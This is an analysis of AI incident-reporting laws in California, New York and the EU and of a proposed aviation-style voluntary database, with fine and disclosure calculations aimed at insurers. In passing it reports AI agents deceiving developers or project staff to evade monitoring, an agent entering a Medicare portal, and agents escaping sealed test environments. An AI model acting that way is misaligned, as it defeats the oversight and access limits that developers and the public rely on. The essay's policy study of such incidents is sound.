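Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. The deadline and fines in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the law before the amendment. Illinois also adopted a 72-hour deadline in July 2026, according to CSIS.

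California's law has four triggers. Three require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes

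The fourth trigger covers a kind of near miss. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the developer has to report it, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

Most AI incidents that became public in 2026 would probably fall outside these triggers. OpenAI's model entered an Australian Medicare portal, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. In the UK government's test, an agent deceived people running a software project, but California's fourth trigger applies only when a model deceives its own developer.

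*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's, so New York probably won't receive reports of most near misses either. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes violations of fundamental rights, but it also requires harm. The code treats near misses mainly as background to a serious incident.

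The reports that insurers could learn most from are therefore largely voluntary. A developer might have dozens of near misses a year without having to report any of them to these authorities.

### Are the fines large enough?

California fines developers for failing to report an incident, but not for an incident they report. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, every developer would therefore report, because reporting brings no penalty. In practice, reporting may harm a developer in other ways, so Laube and Böhme's formula is a better guide.

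The table shows how likely discovery must be for a developer facing the maximum fine to report. The middle and bottom rows use the earlier example of a developer with a bad incident record, which stood to pay $4 million more in premiums and $40 million more in expected damages. The EU column is for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

| Cost of reporting | California ($1 million) | New York, later violation ($3 million) | EU ($1.5 billion) |
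|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 20% | 8% | 0.02% |
| $4 million | 80% | 57% | 0.3% |
| $40 million | 98% | 93% | 3% |

The American fines are too small to matter much to a developer that expects a serious lawsuit. California requires smaller frontier developers to report too, but it can fine only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter even to a developer that is unlikely to be caught, but regulators rarely impose the maximum.

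A developer that covers up an incident risks losing more than the fine. If exposure would also cost it $100 million in lost customers, the 98% figure in the California column falls to 28%. A reporting law may work mostly by making silence an offence, so that a company can no longer defend it.

Regulators still need a way to find out about incidents that developers don't report. Laube and Böhme rely on audits for this, but California's law doesn't create them. Instead, it lets members of the public report incidents and prohibits developers from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general about serious dangers or violations. This could work well, because a developer can't easily hide an incident from the engineers who investigated it.

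But whistleblowers can't report an incident that nobody has noticed. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer never has to report one it hasn't found. This is fairer than fining firms for incidents they didn't know about, as the auditors in Laube and Böhme's model do, but it gives a developer less reason to search its logs. Anthropic's first three incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, and even if they had met one of California's triggers, the 15 days wouldn't have started until late July.

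### Can an insurer use a report it never sees?

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with other parts of the government, but the law makes no provision for sharing them with insurers. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. EU officials must also protect confidential business information.

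An insurer will learn little from California's yearly reports. If five developers each average 0.1 reportable incidents a year, about 61% of the reports will describe no incidents. In the other years, an insurer may learn that a developer had an incident but not which one.

New York may have an advantage because the agency that receives developers' reports also regulates insurance companies. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill would have sent the reports to the attorney general, but the final version sends them to the Department of Financial Services. The department's staff could compare developers' incidents with their insurance premiums, or publish statistics that an actuary could use. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rule-making powers under the Act as broad, so much will probably depend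 on the rules it writes. The department may also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Insurers can also ask the developer directly for a copy of everything it has filed with the regulator. California's law doesn't forbid developers from sharing these reports. Asking for copies would partly solve Dye's problem, because a developer that has filed a report can't plausibly claim that it has nothing to disclose.

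The copy may not be very informative, though. California's reporting form has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the root cause or the estimated loss.

Giving insurers the reports could also make developers less willing to file them. Suppose a confidential report costs a developer nothing, so it always files. If its insurer then demands a copy and raises the premium by $4 million, the developer will file in California only if it thinks concealment has at least an 80% chance of discovery. So a government may have to choose between collecting more reports and letting insurers use them to set premiums. Larger fines make that choice easier, since at the EU's maximum fine the developer will file if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 0.3%.

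A confidential report to a regulator can help an insurer that never reads it. If the regulator learns how one developer's agents escaped from a test and warns other developers, insurers may face fewer claims. The regulator can also publish its own estimate of how often accidents happen, as the NRC did for nuclear reactors, partly from two near misses.

### Copying aviation

CSIS proposes a federal incident database run by the standards agency NIST. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously. Reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, which would probably require an act of Congress.

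The model for the voluntary track is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, including near misses that no regulator would otherwise hear about. NASA removes anything that identifies the sender. Under FAA rules, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless there was a crash or a crime.

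A pilot who makes a mistake has good reason to report it, because the FAA does suspend licences and air traffic control may already have recorded the mistake. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the pilot faces a real expected sanction for staying silent and loses almost nothing by reporting.

AI developers would get much less from the same offer. American regulators can impose few penalties for a near miss, so protection from those penalties is worth little. Lawsuits are the bigger threat, because a plaintiff could demand the report unless legal privilege or a statute protected it. CSIS argues that the voluntary track needs no legislation, but it also says that legislation could protect reports from plaintiffs and public-records requests. Without a statute, the voluntary track would lack the protection developers probably want most.

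Anonymity is also much harder to provide. A report that a pilot descended too early could come from any of thousands of people, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose there are five, and a report describes an agent that used an unreleased model and escaped from a cybersecurity test. If only three of them run such tests and only two of those had an unreleased model that month, an outsider has a 50% chance of guessing the company. If the other company reads the report, it will know who wrote it. NIST could remove the details about the test and the model, but they may be the most useful part.

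Another difficulty, which CSIS plays down, is that incident reports could help attackers. The most serious incidents disclosed in 2026 were break-ins, and a detailed account of how an agent got out of a sealed environment could help somebody repeat it. CSIS argues that AI incidents are mostly safe to share, because an attacker learns nothing from hearing that a chatbot invented a medical billing code. That is true of many mistakes in ordinary business use.

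CSIS also hopes actuaries could use the voluntary reports to estimate how often AI systems fail. The reports alone can't support that estimate, because nobody would know how many incidents went unreported or how much the systems were used.

The proposal works much better for deployers. There are thousands of them, so a hospital could remain anonymous while reporting that its note-taking software had invented a drug dose. Their reports could also reveal something about developers if NIST kept the model's name in them.

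Suppose developer A's models handle 50% of business use and developer B's handle 25%, and deployers file 300 reports about each. If customers of both are equally willing to report and use the models for similar work, B's models cause problems at twice the rate of A's. An insurer could learn this without either developer's consent. But deployers' reports would not cover a developer's own tests, where all four of Anthropic's disclosed break-ins took place.
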